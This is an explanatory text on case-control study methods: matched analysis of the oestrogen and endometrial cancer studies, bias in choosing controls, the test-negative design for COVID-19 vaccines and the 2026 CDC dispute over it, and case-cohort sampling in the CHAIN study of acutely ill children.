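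The best estimate of ψ is the value at which the expected number of exposed cases equals the observed number. There were 51 exposed cases, excluding the five sets in which everyone was exposed. At ψ = 7.95, the expected numbers in sets with one, two, three and four exposed women are 4.7, 15.1, 15.7 and 15.5, which add up to 51.

### Matched pairs

With one control per case, the calculation can be done by hand. IARC used the first of each case's four controls. In 27 pairs both women had used oestrogens, and in 4 pairs neither had. These concordant pairs are uninformative because swapping the case and the control would leave the data unchanged. Of the 32 discordant pairs, only the case was exposed in 29 and only the control in 3.

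Setting M and m to 1 gives a probability of ψ / (ψ + 1) that the exposed woman in a discordant pair is the case. The likelihood is therefore

[ψ / (ψ + 1)]²⁹ × [1 / (ψ + 1)]³,

which is largest when ψ / (ψ + 1) equals 29/32. The estimate of ψ is the ratio of the two kinds of discordant pair, 29/3, or 9.67. Its exact 95% confidence interval is 3.0 to 49.6. The upper limit is so high because only three pairs had an exposed control and an unexposed case.

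An ordinary logistic regression with an intercept for each pair gives a very different answer. The fitted probabilities in each pair must add up to one, since each pair has one case. If the exposed member of a discordant pair has a fitted probability p, the unexposed member has 1 − p. The odds ratio between them is

[p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]².

The fitted number of exposed cases must also equal the observed number, so p is 29/32 and p / (1 − p) is 29/3. The ordinary model therefore estimates the odds ratio as 9.67², or 93.4. A true odds ratio of 2 would tend to be estimated as 4, and one of 0.5 as 0.25. Collecting more pairs does not remove this bias, because each pair adds another intercept to estimate.

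The three analyses can be compared on the same women:

| Odds ratio for oestrogen use | First control only | All four controls |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 9.67 | 7.95 |
| Ignoring the matching | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| Ordinary model, one intercept per set | 93.4 | 13.7 |

The error shrinks slowly as the sets grow. According to IARC, with two cases and two controls per set, a true odds ratio of 2 is estimated at about 2.5. With ten of each, the estimate is still about 4% too high for a true odds ratio of 2 and about 15% too high for a true odds ratio of 10.

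The conditional model also makes it easier to adjust for factors that the investigators did not match on. Investigators used to keep only pairs whose members were alike on the extra factor. In the analysis of gall-bladder disease, doing this for high blood pressure cut the number of useful pairs from 18 to 8 and gave an unstable odds ratio of 7.0. Including both gall-bladder disease and high blood pressure in a conditional regression gave an odds ratio of 2.6 for gall-bladder disease, the same as without adjustment. The regression requires the extra assumption that the effect of high blood pressure multiplies with those of the matching factors.

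### Were oestrogens only revealing the cancers?

In 1978, Ralph Horwitz and Alvan Feinstein of Yale raised an objection that this arithmetic could not resolve. Oestrogens can make the uterus bleed, and a woman who bleeds after menopause usually has a dilatation and curettage (D&C), in which a doctor scrapes tissue from the lining of the uterus for examination. If many women have endometrial cancers that cause no symptoms, doctors will detect them more often in oestrogen users than in other women, even if oestrogens do not cause the disease. Epidemiologists call this detection bias.

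Horwitz and Feinstein proposed to remove detection bias by choosing controls who had been through the same examination as the cases. Their odds ratio was about 12 with a conventional control group and 1.7 with controls who had undergone a D&C or a hysterectomy. They concluded that earlier studies had greatly exaggerated the danger.

George Hutchison and Kenneth Rothman replied in the same journal that the remedy was worse than the bias. They argued that most endometrial cancers eventually cause bleeding and come to a doctor's attention anyway, so detection could explain only a small part of the association. If oestrogens were harmless and doctors found every cancer among users, they would have to miss seven out of eight among non-users to produce an odds ratio of 8. If they found 80% of the cancers among non-users, the ratio would be only 1.25.

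They also objected to the new controls, because women who have a D&C but turn out not to have cancer usually had some other reason to bleed, and oestrogens are a common one. Greenland and Neutra (1981) later examined both the bias and the suggested remedies in *An analysis of detection bias and proposed corrections*.

An invented example shows how the remedy can bias the odds ratio. Suppose that 20,000 of 100,000 women take oestrogens, that the drugs multiply the risk of cancer by five, and that doctors find every cancer. In a year, 100 users and 80 non-users develop it. Controls drawn from the whole population have exposure odds of about 20 to 80, which gives the correct odds ratio of 5. Now suppose that bleeding from harmless causes leads to a D&C in 3% of users and 1% of non-users. About 600 users and 800 non-users without cancer then have the procedure. If the controls are drawn from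 these women, the odds ratio is (100 × 800) / (80 × 600), or about 1.7, which is a third of the true value because users without cancer are three times as likely as non-users to have a D&C.

Horwitz and Feinstein raised another problem in *The problem of "protopathic bias" in case-control studies*. A doctor may prescribe oestrogens for bleeding that an undiagnosed cancer has caused, in which case the disease leads to the exposure. About 10% of the oestrogen users in one study said a doctor had prescribed the drug for uterine bleeding. In another, the figure was seven of 23. Even the lower figure matters, because so few cases were unexposed. Counting 6 of the 56 exposed cases in Los Angeles as unexposed would reduce the unmatched odds ratio from 7.9 to 3.8.

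Undiagnosed cancer at the start of treatment is a poor explanation for the risk among long-term users, however. Ziel and Finkle found a risk ratio of 5.6 for one to five years of use and 13.9 for seven years or more. A woman whose cancer was already causing bleeding when she started taking oestrogens is unlikely to have gone undiagnosed for seven years.

If detection bias explained the association, with oestrogens only bringing cancers to light sooner, users should have an excess of early cancers but not of advanced ones. Shapiro and colleagues (1985), in *Risk of localized and widespread endometrial cancer*, compared 425 cases with 792 controls. For women who had used conjugated oestrogens for at least a year, the risk ratio was 5.2 for early-stage cancer and 3.1 (95% interval 1.5 to 6.4) for advanced cancer. The risk also remained higher after women stopped taking the drugs, when any bleeding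 caused by the drugs should have stopped too.

The larger ratio for early cancers may partly reflect detection bias, though the two intervals overlap, and cancers caused by oestrogens may grow more slowly. The ratio for advanced cancers is much harder to attribute to detection bias. Horwitz, Feinstein and Robboy (1982) continued the argument in a letter to the *Lancet*, *Detection bias in endometrial cancer*, but most epidemiologists came to accept that oestrogens taken alone cause the disease. IARC now classifies such treatment as carcinogenic. A review on GLOWM, an online library of women's medicine, lists nine studies with risk ratios between 2 and 11, most often between 3 and 8. It estimates the risk of developing the cancer in the ten years after age 50 as 3.6% for users and 0.8% for non-users.

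### Where controls should come from

Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues (1992), in the first paper of the *Selection of Controls* series, state the general rule behind the dispute as the study-base principle. The study base consists of everyone who would have entered the study as a case if they had developed the disease, but only for the periods when that was true. Controls should represent the exposures in this base, not necessarily those in the general population. Investigators may exclude any group from the controls if they also exclude it from the cases.

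Some studies define the base first and then look for every case in it, as Mack and colleagues did with their retirement community. The roster made it easy to sample controls, so the main risk was missing some of the cases. Other studies start with the cases, such as all patients with a disease at one hospital. The base is then everyone who would have gone to that hospital with the disease, and those people may be hard to identify. Patients with other illnesses can stand in for them if they would have come to the same hospital with the case disease and if their own illnesses are unrelated to the exposure.

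The women who had a D&C probably met the first condition but not the second, as Wacholder, Silverman and colleagues explain in the second paper of the series (1992). Horwitz and Feinstein's choice was not unreasonable, because Miettinen had described patients with an "imitation disease", which has the same symptoms as the case disease, as ideal controls, but only if the exposure does not affect the imitation disease. Vaccine studies that use people who test negative as controls rely on the same assumption.

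A study of coffee and pancreatic cancer had the opposite problem, too little exposure among the controls. In 1981, Brian MacMahon and colleagues reported that people who drank at least three cups a day had 2.7 times the risk of people who drank none. Their controls were other patients of the doctors who had treated the cases. Many of these doctors specialized in digestive diseases, and patients with ulcers and similar complaints often cut down on coffee. Suppose 85% of the study base drinks coffee and coffee has no effect on the cancer. Then 85% of the cases drink it too, but if only 75% of the controls do, the odds ratio is (85 × 25) / (15 × 75), or 1.9. The same group later failed to confirm its finding.

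### Equal accuracy

Even well-chosen controls can bias a study if they report their exposure differently from the cases. Under the comparable accuracy principle, errors in measuring exposure should be equally common in both groups. Wacholder and colleagues use an invented example to show that following this principle does not always reduce bias. In the example, 80% of cases and 40% of controls are exposed, so the true odds ratio is 6. If investigators misclassify 20% of exposed and 20% of unexposed cases but no controls, the estimated ratio falls to 3.2. If they also misclassify controls at the same rates, it falls further, to 2.7.

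The principle matters because unequal errors can create an association where none exists. If 40% of both groups were exposed, misclassifying only the cases in this way would give an odds ratio of 1.18, while equal errors in both groups would leave it at 1. Pharmacy records that predate the diagnosis are useful because a woman's illness cannot change them.

### Overmatching

The remaining principle, deconfounding, is that other causes of the disease should not distort the comparison. Investigators can adjust for the causes they have measured, and can reduce distortion from unmeasured ones by choosing controls as similar as possible to the cases, such as siblings or neighbours. Taken too far, this becomes overmatching, which Wacholder and colleagues define as matching that causes bias or reduces efficiency.

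Matching on a factor that is related to the exposure but does not affect the disease widens the confidence interval, though a matched analysis still gives the right odds ratio. For example, smokers tend to have yellow fingers, but yellow fingers are unrelated to lung cancer once smoking is taken into account. Matching on them would produce many pairs in which both people smoke or neither does, and these pairs are uninformative. In Breslow's calculations, matching on such a factor, whose odds ratio with the exposure was ten, raised the variance by 26% when the exposure had no effect and by 44% when the exposure multiplied the disease rate by ten.

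If a factor affects the disease but is unrelated to the exposure, matching on it is futile. Breslow notes that matching individual pairs on it can also lose some precision.

The worst kind of overmatching is matching on a step between the exposure and the disease. Oestrogens can cause endometrial hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the lining of the uterus that sometimes develops into cancer. Matching on hyperplasia would mean comparing cases only with controls who had the same hyperplasia status. The comparison would leave out the cancers that oestrogens cause by producing hyperplasia, and the odds ratio would be too low. No later analysis of the matched data can correct this, because the investigators chose controls who share the effects of the exposure.

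## COVID-19 vaccines: the test-negative design

In spring 2026, the acting director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Jay Bhattacharya, kept a study of COVID-19 vaccines out of the agency's journal because he objected to its design. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the study had passed the agency's scientific review and was due to appear on 19 March. *JAMA Network Open* published it on 23 June. The study estimated that the 2025–26 vaccine reduced hospital admissions for COVID-19 by 55% and visits to emergency departments and urgent care clinics by 50%.

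According to CIDRAP's *Study suggests 2025-26 COVID vaccine cuts emergency, urgent care visits by half*, the study used data collected between September and December 2025 from 253 emergency and urgent care sites and 179 hospitals in seven states. Only 11% of the patients had received the new vaccine. MLO's *New study measures current COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness* reports more than 85,000 emergency or urgent care visits and more than 26,000 hospital stays. All the patients were adults without weakened immune systems who had a COVID-like illness. Pharmacy Times (2026) reports that the researchers adjusted for demographic characteristics, region and time.

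The disputed method, the test-negative design, is a type of case-control study. Everyone in it seeks care for similar symptoms and takes a test. Those who test positive are the cases, and the rest are the controls. Canadian researchers first published influenza vaccine estimates from this design in 2005, and it has since become the most common way to monitor influenza and COVID-19 vaccines.

### Differences in who seeks care

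Vaccine effectiveness is one minus the odds ratio for vaccination. In an invented example from KFF's *Estimating Effectiveness of Influenza and COVID-19 Vaccines*, 30 of 100 cases and 60 of 100 controls are vaccinated. The odds ratio is (30 × 40) / (70 × 60), or 0.29, so the effectiveness is 71%.

The design is meant to remove a bias that arises because vaccinated people may be more likely to see a doctor when ill. Suppose half of a population of 100,000 has had a vaccine that halves the risk of COVID-19 and has no effect on other illnesses. Among people who fall ill, 60% of the vaccinated and 30% of the unvaccinated seek care.

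| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Ill with COVID-19 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Seek care and test positive | 300 | 300 |
| Ill with something else | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Seek care and test negative | 1,200 | 600 |

Clinics see 300 cases from each group, so comparing these cases with controls from the general population would make the vaccine look ineffective. The test-negative odds ratio is (300 × 600) / (300 × 1,200), or 0.5, which gives the correct effectiveness of 50%.

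To see why, let R₁ and R₀ be the risks of COVID-19 for vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and Q₁ and Q₀ their risks of other illnesses with the same symptoms. Let N₁ and N₀ be the sizes of the two groups, and s₁ and s₀ the probabilities that an ill person seeks care. The odds ratio is then

(s₁N₁R₁ × s₀N₀Q₀) / (s₀N₀R₀ × s₁N₁Q₁) = (R₁ / R₀) × (Q₀ / Q₁).

Care-seeking and the size of each group cancel out of the odds ratio. If vaccination does not affect other illnesses, Q₀/Q₁ is 1 and the odds ratio equals the risk ratio. The controls then satisfy the study-base principle, because they would have become cases if COVID-19 had made them ill.

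### Effects on other illnesses

The condition that Q₁ equals Q₀ failed in the oestrogen dispute because the drugs caused the bleeding that brought controls to a doctor. For vaccines, randomised trials can test the condition by comparing how often vaccinated and placebo participants fall ill but test negative.

In *Evaluating the Test-Negative Design for COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness Using Randomized Trial Data*, Andrews, Halloran and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of vaccination on illnesses other than COVID-19 in ten groups of participants from five COVID-19 vaccine trials. The effect was close to zero in nine groups. In the tenth, the Moderna vaccine appeared to reduce these illnesses by 15.5% (95% interval 7.4% to 22.8%). This may be a real effect, but the tests may also have missed some COVID-19 infections, or participants may have guessed from side effects that they had received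 the vaccine and changed their behaviour.

A reduction of 15.5% matters little for a very effective vaccine. If the true effectiveness were 93.2%, the design would give an estimate of 1 − 0.068/0.845, or 92.0%, but if it were 50%, the estimate would be only 41%.

In *The test-negative design*, De Serres, Skowronski and colleagues (2013) found that influenza vaccination had almost no effect on other illnesses in three of four trial datasets, but vaccinated children had slightly more of these illnesses in the fourth. They also mention a trial with 115 participants in which vaccinated people had more infections with other viruses, though a study of more than 3,000 patients over six seasons found no such association. An increase in other illnesses would make the vaccine look more effective than it is by adding vaccinated people to the controls.

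### How testing can create an association

In the example above, the difference in care-seeking between vaccinated and unvaccinated people cancelled because it was the same for both kinds of illness. It does not cancel if the difference depends on whether people have COVID-19 or another illness.

Suppose a vaccine has no effect, and 3,000 vaccinated and 3,000 unvaccinated people fall ill. In each group, 1,000 have COVID-19 and 2,000 have something else. COVID-19 is usually worse, so symptoms alone bring 40% of people with COVID-19 to a clinic, compared with 20% of the others. Vaccinated people are also more cautious, so a quarter of those who would otherwise have stayed at home go anyway.

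| | COVID-19 | Other illness |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated people who are ill | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Unvaccinated people who are ill | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Vaccinated people who take a test | 550 | 800 |
| Unvaccinated people who take a test | 400 | 400 |

Among everyone who is ill, the odds ratio is 1. Among those tested, it is (550 × 400) / (400 × 800), or 0.69, so a useless vaccine appears to be 31% effective. Epidemiologists call this collider bias, because both vaccination and infection influence whether a person enters the study. The vaccinated people are more cautious, so many of them get tested for mild illnesses, which are less likely to be COVID-19, while unvaccinated people with similar illnesses stay at home.

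The bias can also make a vaccine look worse than it is. Suppose vaccinated people more often test themselves at home and visit a clinic for treatment if the result is positive. If 60% of vaccinated people with COVID-19 sought care, compared with 40% of everyone else who was ill, the odds ratio for the same useless vaccine would be 1.5, as if the vaccine increased the risk of COVID-19.

The odds ratio is multiplied by

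(s₁ for COVID-19 / s₁ for other illnesses) / (s₀ for COVID-19 / s₀ for other illnesses).

For a useless vaccine to appear 55% effective, this factor would have to be 0.45. That is hard to reach when nearly everyone ill enough to need hospital care goes. If at least 90% of people in all four groups went, the factor could be no lower than 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the apparent effectiveness no higher than 19%. Selection into testing is therefore a greater concern for the urgent care estimate than for the hospital admissions estimate, provided that hospitals test vaccinated and unvaccinated patients alike.

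### Errors in the test

A test's sensitivity is the proportion of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the proportion of people without it who test negative. De Serres and colleagues point out that specificity matters more in this design. In the first example, where the true effectiveness is 50%, a test that misses 20% of infections but gives no false positives reduces the estimate only to 48%. A test that finds every infection but gives false positives for 5% of the other patients reduces it to 45%. False positives bias the estimate more because they add patients with other illnesses, which the vaccine does not prevent, to a much smaller group of cases.

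These calculations assume that errors are equally common in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Andrews and colleagues note that the Moderna vaccine reduces the amount of virus in people who become infected, so tests may miss more infections among the vaccinated, which would exaggerate effectiveness. When the researchers classified each illness by a single randomly chosen test, they misclassified 5% to 28% of cases, depending on the trial, but the resulting bias was negligible.

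### Timing and earlier infections

The design does not remove ordinary confounding, such as confounding by calendar time. Suppose a vaccine has no effect, and 5% of people have had it in September and 25% in December. Clinics see 400 cases and 400 controls in September, and 100 cases and 400 controls in December. Overall, 45 of the 500 cases and 120 of the 800 controls have had the vaccine, which gives an odds ratio of 0.56 and an apparent effectiveness of 44%. Within each month the odds ratio is 1, so adjusting for time removes the error.

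Earlier infections are harder to deal with because records of them are incomplete. ABC News' *What to know about COVID-19 study that was finally published* (2026) reports that the CDC-led study did not account for previous infections or earlier vaccine doses. The study's estimates therefore describe the protection the new vaccine added to people's existing immunity.

KFF notes that ignoring infection history can make a vaccine look less effective than it is. For example, suppose a recent infection halves the risk of COVID-19, and that 60% of unvaccinated people and 40% of vaccinated people have had one. These infections lower the average risk by 30% among unvaccinated people and by 20% among vaccinated people. A vaccine that is 50% effective would then appear to be about 43% effective (1 − 0.5 × 0.8/0.7 ≈ 0.43).

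### Checks against randomised trials

Researchers can use a randomised trial to check whether the test-negative design gives the right answer, by analysing the same participants under both designs. De Serres and colleagues did this with four datasets from trials of a nasal influenza vaccine and two from trials of palivizumab, an antibody that protects infants against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). Two of the four authors worked for MedImmune, which made the influenza vaccine.

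In the first trial, 14 of 1,070 vaccinated children and 94 of 532 children given a placebo caught influenza, so the efficacy was 92.6%. For the test-negative analysis, the controls were the 841 vaccinated and 345 unvaccinated children who had tested negative and never positive. The odds ratio is (14 × 345) / (94 × 841), or 0.061, which gives an efficacy estimate of 93.9%.

The slight overestimate comes from leaving out children who tested negative for one illness and positive for another. This removed 79 unvaccinated children but only 10 vaccinated ones, because unvaccinated children caught influenza more often. Keeping them as controls gives 92.6%, the same as in the trial.

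The table compares the two analyses for these trials and for three of the groups Andrews and colleagues studied. The ranges cover the results from different ways of selecting tests.

| Trial | Randomised comparison | Test-negative analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza vaccine, children, first year | 92.6% | 93.9% |
| Influenza vaccine, children, second year | 87.1% | 87.8% |
| Influenza vaccine, toddlers | 63.8% | 65.0% |
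| Influenza vaccine, age 60 or over | 43.1% | 43.3% |
| Palivizumab, premature birth or lung disease | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Palivizumab, heart disease | 45.3% | 42.1% |
| Moderna COVID-19 vaccine | 93.2% | 92.5–94.0% |
| Janssen COVID-19 vaccine, United States | 72.9% | 70.8–71.1% |
| Sanofi two-strain COVID-19 vaccine, previously infected people | 75.1% | 57.9–68.4% |

The estimates agreed closely except for the Sanofi vaccine, where the confidence intervals still overlapped. In another group from the Sanofi trials, people with no earlier infection, the test-negative estimates were below zero, with very wide intervals. Across the COVID-19 trials, the test-negative datasets were less than a quarter the size of the full trials but kept most of the cases. Their estimates had two to three times the variance of those from the full trials.

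These comparisons are good evidence that the vaccines had little effect on other illnesses and that test errors caused little bias. They are not evidence about who gets tested outside trials, because the trials told all participants to report symptoms and tested them under the same rules. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge this and say that studies outside trials must still address confounding and selection.

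*Efficacy of Wolbachia-infected mosquito deployments for the control of dengue* (Utarini, Indriani and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, that combined the test-negative design with random assignment. The researchers divided the city into 24 areas and, in 12 chosen at random, released mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them less able to transmit dengue. They then enrolled patients aged 3 to 45 who came to clinics with a fever, and tested them for dengue. In the main analysis, 67 of 2,905 patients from treated areas and 318 of 3,401 from untreated areas had dengue. The odds ratio is (67 × 3,083) / (318 × 2,838), or 0.23, which gives an efficacy of 77.1%.

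Randomisation makes it unlikely that people in the treated and untreated areas already differed in how readily they sought care. Most residents probably also did not know whether their area had received the mosquitoes, and similar numbers of eligible patients came from both sets of areas. However, the 77.1% is a test-negative estimate, so the trial cannot independently confirm the design. *Reduced dengue incidence following deployments of Wolbachia-infected Aedes aegypti in Yogyakarta, Indonesia* provides a rough comparison. This non-randomised study used official case notifications and found a 73% reduction in dengue haemorrhagic fever, a severe form of the disease.

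Outside trials, researchers can compare the design with a cohort study of the same population, as *Evaluating COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness across epidemiologic designs* did with national data from Qatar for 2021. For the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the test-negative estimate was 71.0% against any infection and 96.3% against severe disease. The cohort estimates, adjusted for how often people took tests, were 78.0% and 98.0%. Without that adjustment, the cohort estimates were lower than the test-negative ones. The cohort study is not a gold standard, because it also depends on who gets tested, but the smaller gap for severe disease is consistent with testing habits mattering less for people who are very ill.

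### Bhattacharya's objections and the replies

Bhattacharya said in April that the design would give a biased estimate and that "it's impossible to say which way the bias will go" (Stieber, 2026). He expanded on this in an opinion article for the *Washington Post*. According to the Washington Examiner's *CDC head Jay Bhattacharya hits back at critics*, one of his objections is that the design includes only people with symptoms, and so leaves out vaccinated people who stayed well.

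He is right that the bias can go in either direction, as the two examples of selective testing show. The objection that the design leaves out people who stayed well is weaker, because every case-control study leaves out most of them. In the first example, clinics tested only 2,400 of the 100,000 people, and the design still gave the correct effectiveness.

In a commentary published with the study, the biostatistician Natalie Dean of Emory University accepted that the design "has limitations". CIDRAP quotes her reply that researchers have written extensively about its biases and routinely check how much their results depend on its assumptions. Such checks also have limits. *Bias assessment of a test-negative design study of COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness* (2022) used a questionnaire about behaviour and testing, sent to participants in an early British study, but only 36.5% replied, and they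 may not have been typical.

Defenders also argued that the CDC was being inconsistent. It had used the design for years, and KFF notes that the agency had published an influenza study with it only weeks earlier. Michelle Barron, who co-wrote the COVID-19 study, said that "science was never the issue" and suspected that the health secretary's opposition to vaccines was the reason. The health department replied that it does not start from predetermined conclusions and that careful review is better than risking error.

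Bhattacharya's general objection applies to the influenza study too, so it does not by itself justify treating the COVID-19 study differently. The case for doing so would be stronger with evidence that testing differed between vaccinated and unvaccinated patients in these hospitals, and an estimate of how much. A placebo trial would avoid the problem, but KFF says researchers generally consider such trials unethical for vaccines already approved and in wide use.

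## Deaths of acutely ill children: sampling controls within a cohort

Investigators who already follow a cohort have a list of everyone who could become a case. They can draw controls from it at random and know each person's sampling fraction, so they avoid the difficulty of finding suitable controls that arose in the oestrogen studies. They usually sample because some measurement costs too much to make on everyone.

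Between 2016 and 2019, the Childhood Acute Illness and Nutrition (CHAIN) Network enrolled 3,101 acutely ill children under two at nine hospitals in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, and followed them until 180 days after discharge. Of these children, 350 died, about half after leaving hospital. To find out which biological processes led to these deaths, the investigators needed to measure thousands of proteins, fats and gut microbes in frozen blood and stool, but they could not afford to do this for every child.

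Njunge, Tickell and colleagues (2022) describe their sampling in *The Childhood Acute Illness and Nutrition (CHAIN) network nested case-cohort study protocol*. They first drew a random 24% of the cohort, called the subcohort, which contained 658 survivors and 109 children who died. They then added the other 241 children who died. The resulting sample of 1,008 includes a third of the cohort and every child who died.

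### Rebuilding the cohort

Every death is in the sample, so each has an inverse-probability weight of 1. Each survivor has a weight of 1/0.24, or about 4.2. The 658 survivors then represent 2,742 children, and adding the 350 deaths gives 3,092, nine short of the true total.

The same weights recover the risk of death in each part of the cohort. The table applies them to the counts by nutritional status reported in *Multiomics characterization of acute child illness and mortality* (Espinosa, Njunge and colleagues, 2026). Wasting here means a thin upper arm, and kwashiorkor is malnutrition with swelling.

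| | Deaths | Survivors in the sample | Survivors after weighting | Deaths as a share of the sample | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe wasting or kwashiorkor | 249 | 232 | 967 | 51.8% | 20.5% |
| Moderate wasting | 62 | 168 | 700 | 27.0% | 8.1% |
| No wasting | 39 | 258 | 1,075 | 13.1% | 3.5% |
| All | 350 | 658 | 2,742 | 34.7% | 11.3% |

An analyst could instead ignore the deaths outside the subcohort and give all 767 children in it a weight of 1/0.24. This would be less accurate, because a 24% sample should contain about 84 of the 350 deaths, but this one contained 109. Weighting those 109 would give an estimate of 454 deaths in the full cohort.

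The 11.3% applies to the CHAIN cohort, not to all children admitted to these hospitals. According to *Enteric dysfunction and enteropathogens among hospitalized south Asian and sub-Saharan African children*, CHAIN enrolled extra undernourished children, aiming for a 2:1:2 ratio of severe, moderate and no wasting. If 70% of a hospital's child patients had no wasting, 15% had moderate wasting and 15% had severe wasting, the risks in the table would give an overall risk of 6.7%. Estimating the risk for all admitted children requires a second set of weights, for selection into the cohort.

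Xia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aflatoxin exposure and mortality in acutely ill children*, used both sets of weights to study aflatoxins, poisons from moulds that grow on food. Only 233 of the children who died and 522 of the sampled survivors had enough serum from admission. With weights of 1 for deaths and 1/0.24 for survivors, these children would represent a cohort of 2,408 with a risk of 9.7%. Weights of 350/233 for deaths and 2,751/522 for survivors would restore the cohort's totals, but they would not remove bias if, for example, the children who died before anyone could take enough blood had eaten more contaminated food than the others who died.

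The odds of death were 2.06 times as high among the quarter of children with the most aflatoxin in their blood as among the quarter with the least. Adjusting for nutrition, age, sex, household wealth and hospital reduced this ratio to 1.24 (95% interval 0.68 to 2.27). Among children without wasting, the adjusted odds ratio was 4.84, but this is weak evidence because few of these children died and Xia and colleagues tested three nutritional groups separately.

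The sampling also affects how well a prediction model appears to perform. Espinosa and colleagues trained a model to predict death from laboratory measurements at admission. In 84% of pairs of one child who died and one who survived, the model gave the higher risk to the child who died. A model using only routine clinical data did so in 80% of pairs. These percentages do not depend on how many survivors the investigators sampled, but precision, the share of flagged children who die, does. A model that flags 70% of the deaths and 15% of the survivors would flag 245 deaths and 99 survivors in the sample, a precision of 71%. In the whole cohort, it would flag the same 245 deaths but about 411 survivors, a precision of 37%.

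### When to draw the controls

Because one child in nine died, the odds ratio no longer closely approximates the risk ratio. For severe wasting compared with no wasting, the odds ratio is (249 × 258) / (39 × 232), or 7.1, while the risk ratio is 20.5/3.5, or 5.9. Investigators can obtain the risk ratio from a case-control study by changing who is eligible to be a control.

Let A₁ and A₀ be the numbers of exposed and unexposed cases, and C₁ and C₀ the numbers of exposed and unexposed controls. The odds ratio in the study is

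(A₁ / A₀) / (C₁ / C₀).

The first ratio is the same however investigators choose the controls. If the controls represent everyone in the cohort at the start, C₁/C₀ is the ratio of the two groups' sizes, and the result is the risk ratio. If they represent the time people spent at risk, the result is the rate ratio. If they represent the people who never became cases, the result is the cohort's odds ratio.

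Pearce (2011), in *What does the odds ratio estimate in a case-control study?*, uses a hypothetical cohort of 10,000 exposed and 10,000 unexposed people. The exposed fall ill at a rate of 0.02 a year and the unexposed at 0.01. After ten years the risk is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18.1%, for the exposed and 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, for the unexposed, giving 1,813 and 952 cases. The exposed have spent 90,635 person-years at risk and the unexposed 95,163. The table shows the results of drawing about one control per case in each of the three ways.

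| When investigators draw controls | Who is eligible | Exposed controls | Unexposed controls | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end (cumulative sampling) | People still unaffected | 1,313 | 1,452 | 2.11 | Odds ratio |
| At the start (case-base sampling) | Everyone | 1,383 | 1,383 | 1.90 | Risk ratio |
| As each case occurs (density sampling) | People at risk at that moment | 1,349 | 1,416 | 2.00 | Rate ratio |

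The results differ because exposed people fall ill faster and so make up a shrinking share of those still well. Half the cohort is exposed at the start, compared with 47.5% of those still well after ten years. The later investigators draw the controls, the fewer exposed controls they find and the larger the ratio becomes. None of the three results depends on the disease being rare. Rarity matters only when investigators draw controls at the end and interpret the result as a risk or rate ratio.

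For severe wasting in CHAIN, the rate ratio would be about 6.4, between the risk ratio of 5.9 and the odds ratio of 7.1. This assumes that the ratio of the two groups' death rates stayed constant and that no child dropped out.

Pearce gives another reason to avoid the odds ratio for common outcomes. In a second invented cohort, exposure is equally common among young and old people, so age cannot confound the comparison. The odds ratio is 4.47 for the young and 4.49 for the old, but 3.29 for everyone together, an effect called non-collapsibility. The risk ratio is 3.14 for the young and 1.61 for the old, and the overall figure of 1.90 lies between them, as most readers would expect.

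Drawing controls at the end of follow-up can also tempt investigators to choose people who stayed unusually healthy. *Persistent immune, coagulation and cardiac dysregulation are correlated with later post-discharge mortality* compared 64 severely malnourished children who died between two and six months after discharge with 64 controls who survived a full year without going back into hospital. The investigators excluded readmitted survivors because readmission might have changed their risk of dying, but they did not exclude children who were readmitted before they died.

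Suppose that 800 of 900 survivors stayed out of hospital and 100 returned. If 30% of those who stayed out and 60% of those who returned had a high level of some protein, the share among all survivors would be 33.3%. Using only the survivors who stayed out of hospital as controls would make the odds ratio 17% too high.

### What published studies assumed

*What Do Case-Control Studies Estimate?* (Knol, Vandenbroucke and colleagues, 2008) reviewed how investigators had drawn controls in 150 case-control studies from 20 leading journals. Of the 125 studies with newly diagnosed cases, only 23 sampled from a fixed cohort like CHAIN. The other 102 sampled from a population that people join and leave, such as the residents of a city.

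| What the odds ratio estimated | Assumption needed | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Rate ratio | None, because controls matched cases in time | 48 |
| Rate ratio | Exposure stayed equally common in the population | 57 |
| Risk ratio | The disease was rare | 16 |
| Risk ratio | Dropping out was unrelated to exposure | 1 |
| Unclear | – | 3 |

Four of the 150 studies discussed whether the disease was rare, and none of those four required it to be. None of the 57 studies that relied on stable exposure mentioned it. Textbooks may partly explain these omissions. Of the 26 that Knol and colleagues examined, eight mentioned no assumption and another eight mentioned only rarity.

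A change in exposure during a study can badly bias the results. Suppose the share of people taking a harmless drug rises steadily from 20% to 40% while investigators collect cases. About 30% of the cases will have taken it. If the investigators draw all their controls at the end, 40% of the controls will have taken it, and the odds ratio will be (30 × 60) / (70 × 40), or 0.64, so the drug would seem to prevent the disease. Investigators can avoid this bias by drawing each control on the date of a case's diagnosis and comparing cases only with controls drawn on the same date.

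Knol and colleagues did not check whether exposure had been stable, because the articles gave too little information. It probably was stable in some of the 57 studies, since nine collected cases for a year or less and some exposures, such as genes, hardly change over a few years. The confusion about what the ratio means has lasted. *Do Case-Control Studies Always Estimate Odds Ratios? (2021)* found similar misinterpretations in a small sample of highly cited studies.

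### Two designs for sampling a cohort

CHAIN used the case-cohort design, one of two that investigators with a cohort usually choose between. Prentice proposed it in 1986. Investigators draw a random subcohort at the start, regardless of what later happens to its members, and add every case from outside it. Case-base sampling is an older, related design. According to *A Regression-Based Method for Estimating Risks and Relative Risks in Case-Base Studies*, Kupper and colleagues introduced it and Miettinen later named it. Prentice's design also uses when each case occurred, so it can estimate a rate ratio.

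The alternative is the nested case-control design, which applies density sampling to a cohort. Each time a case occurs, the investigators draw a fixed number of controls from the unaffected people still under observation.

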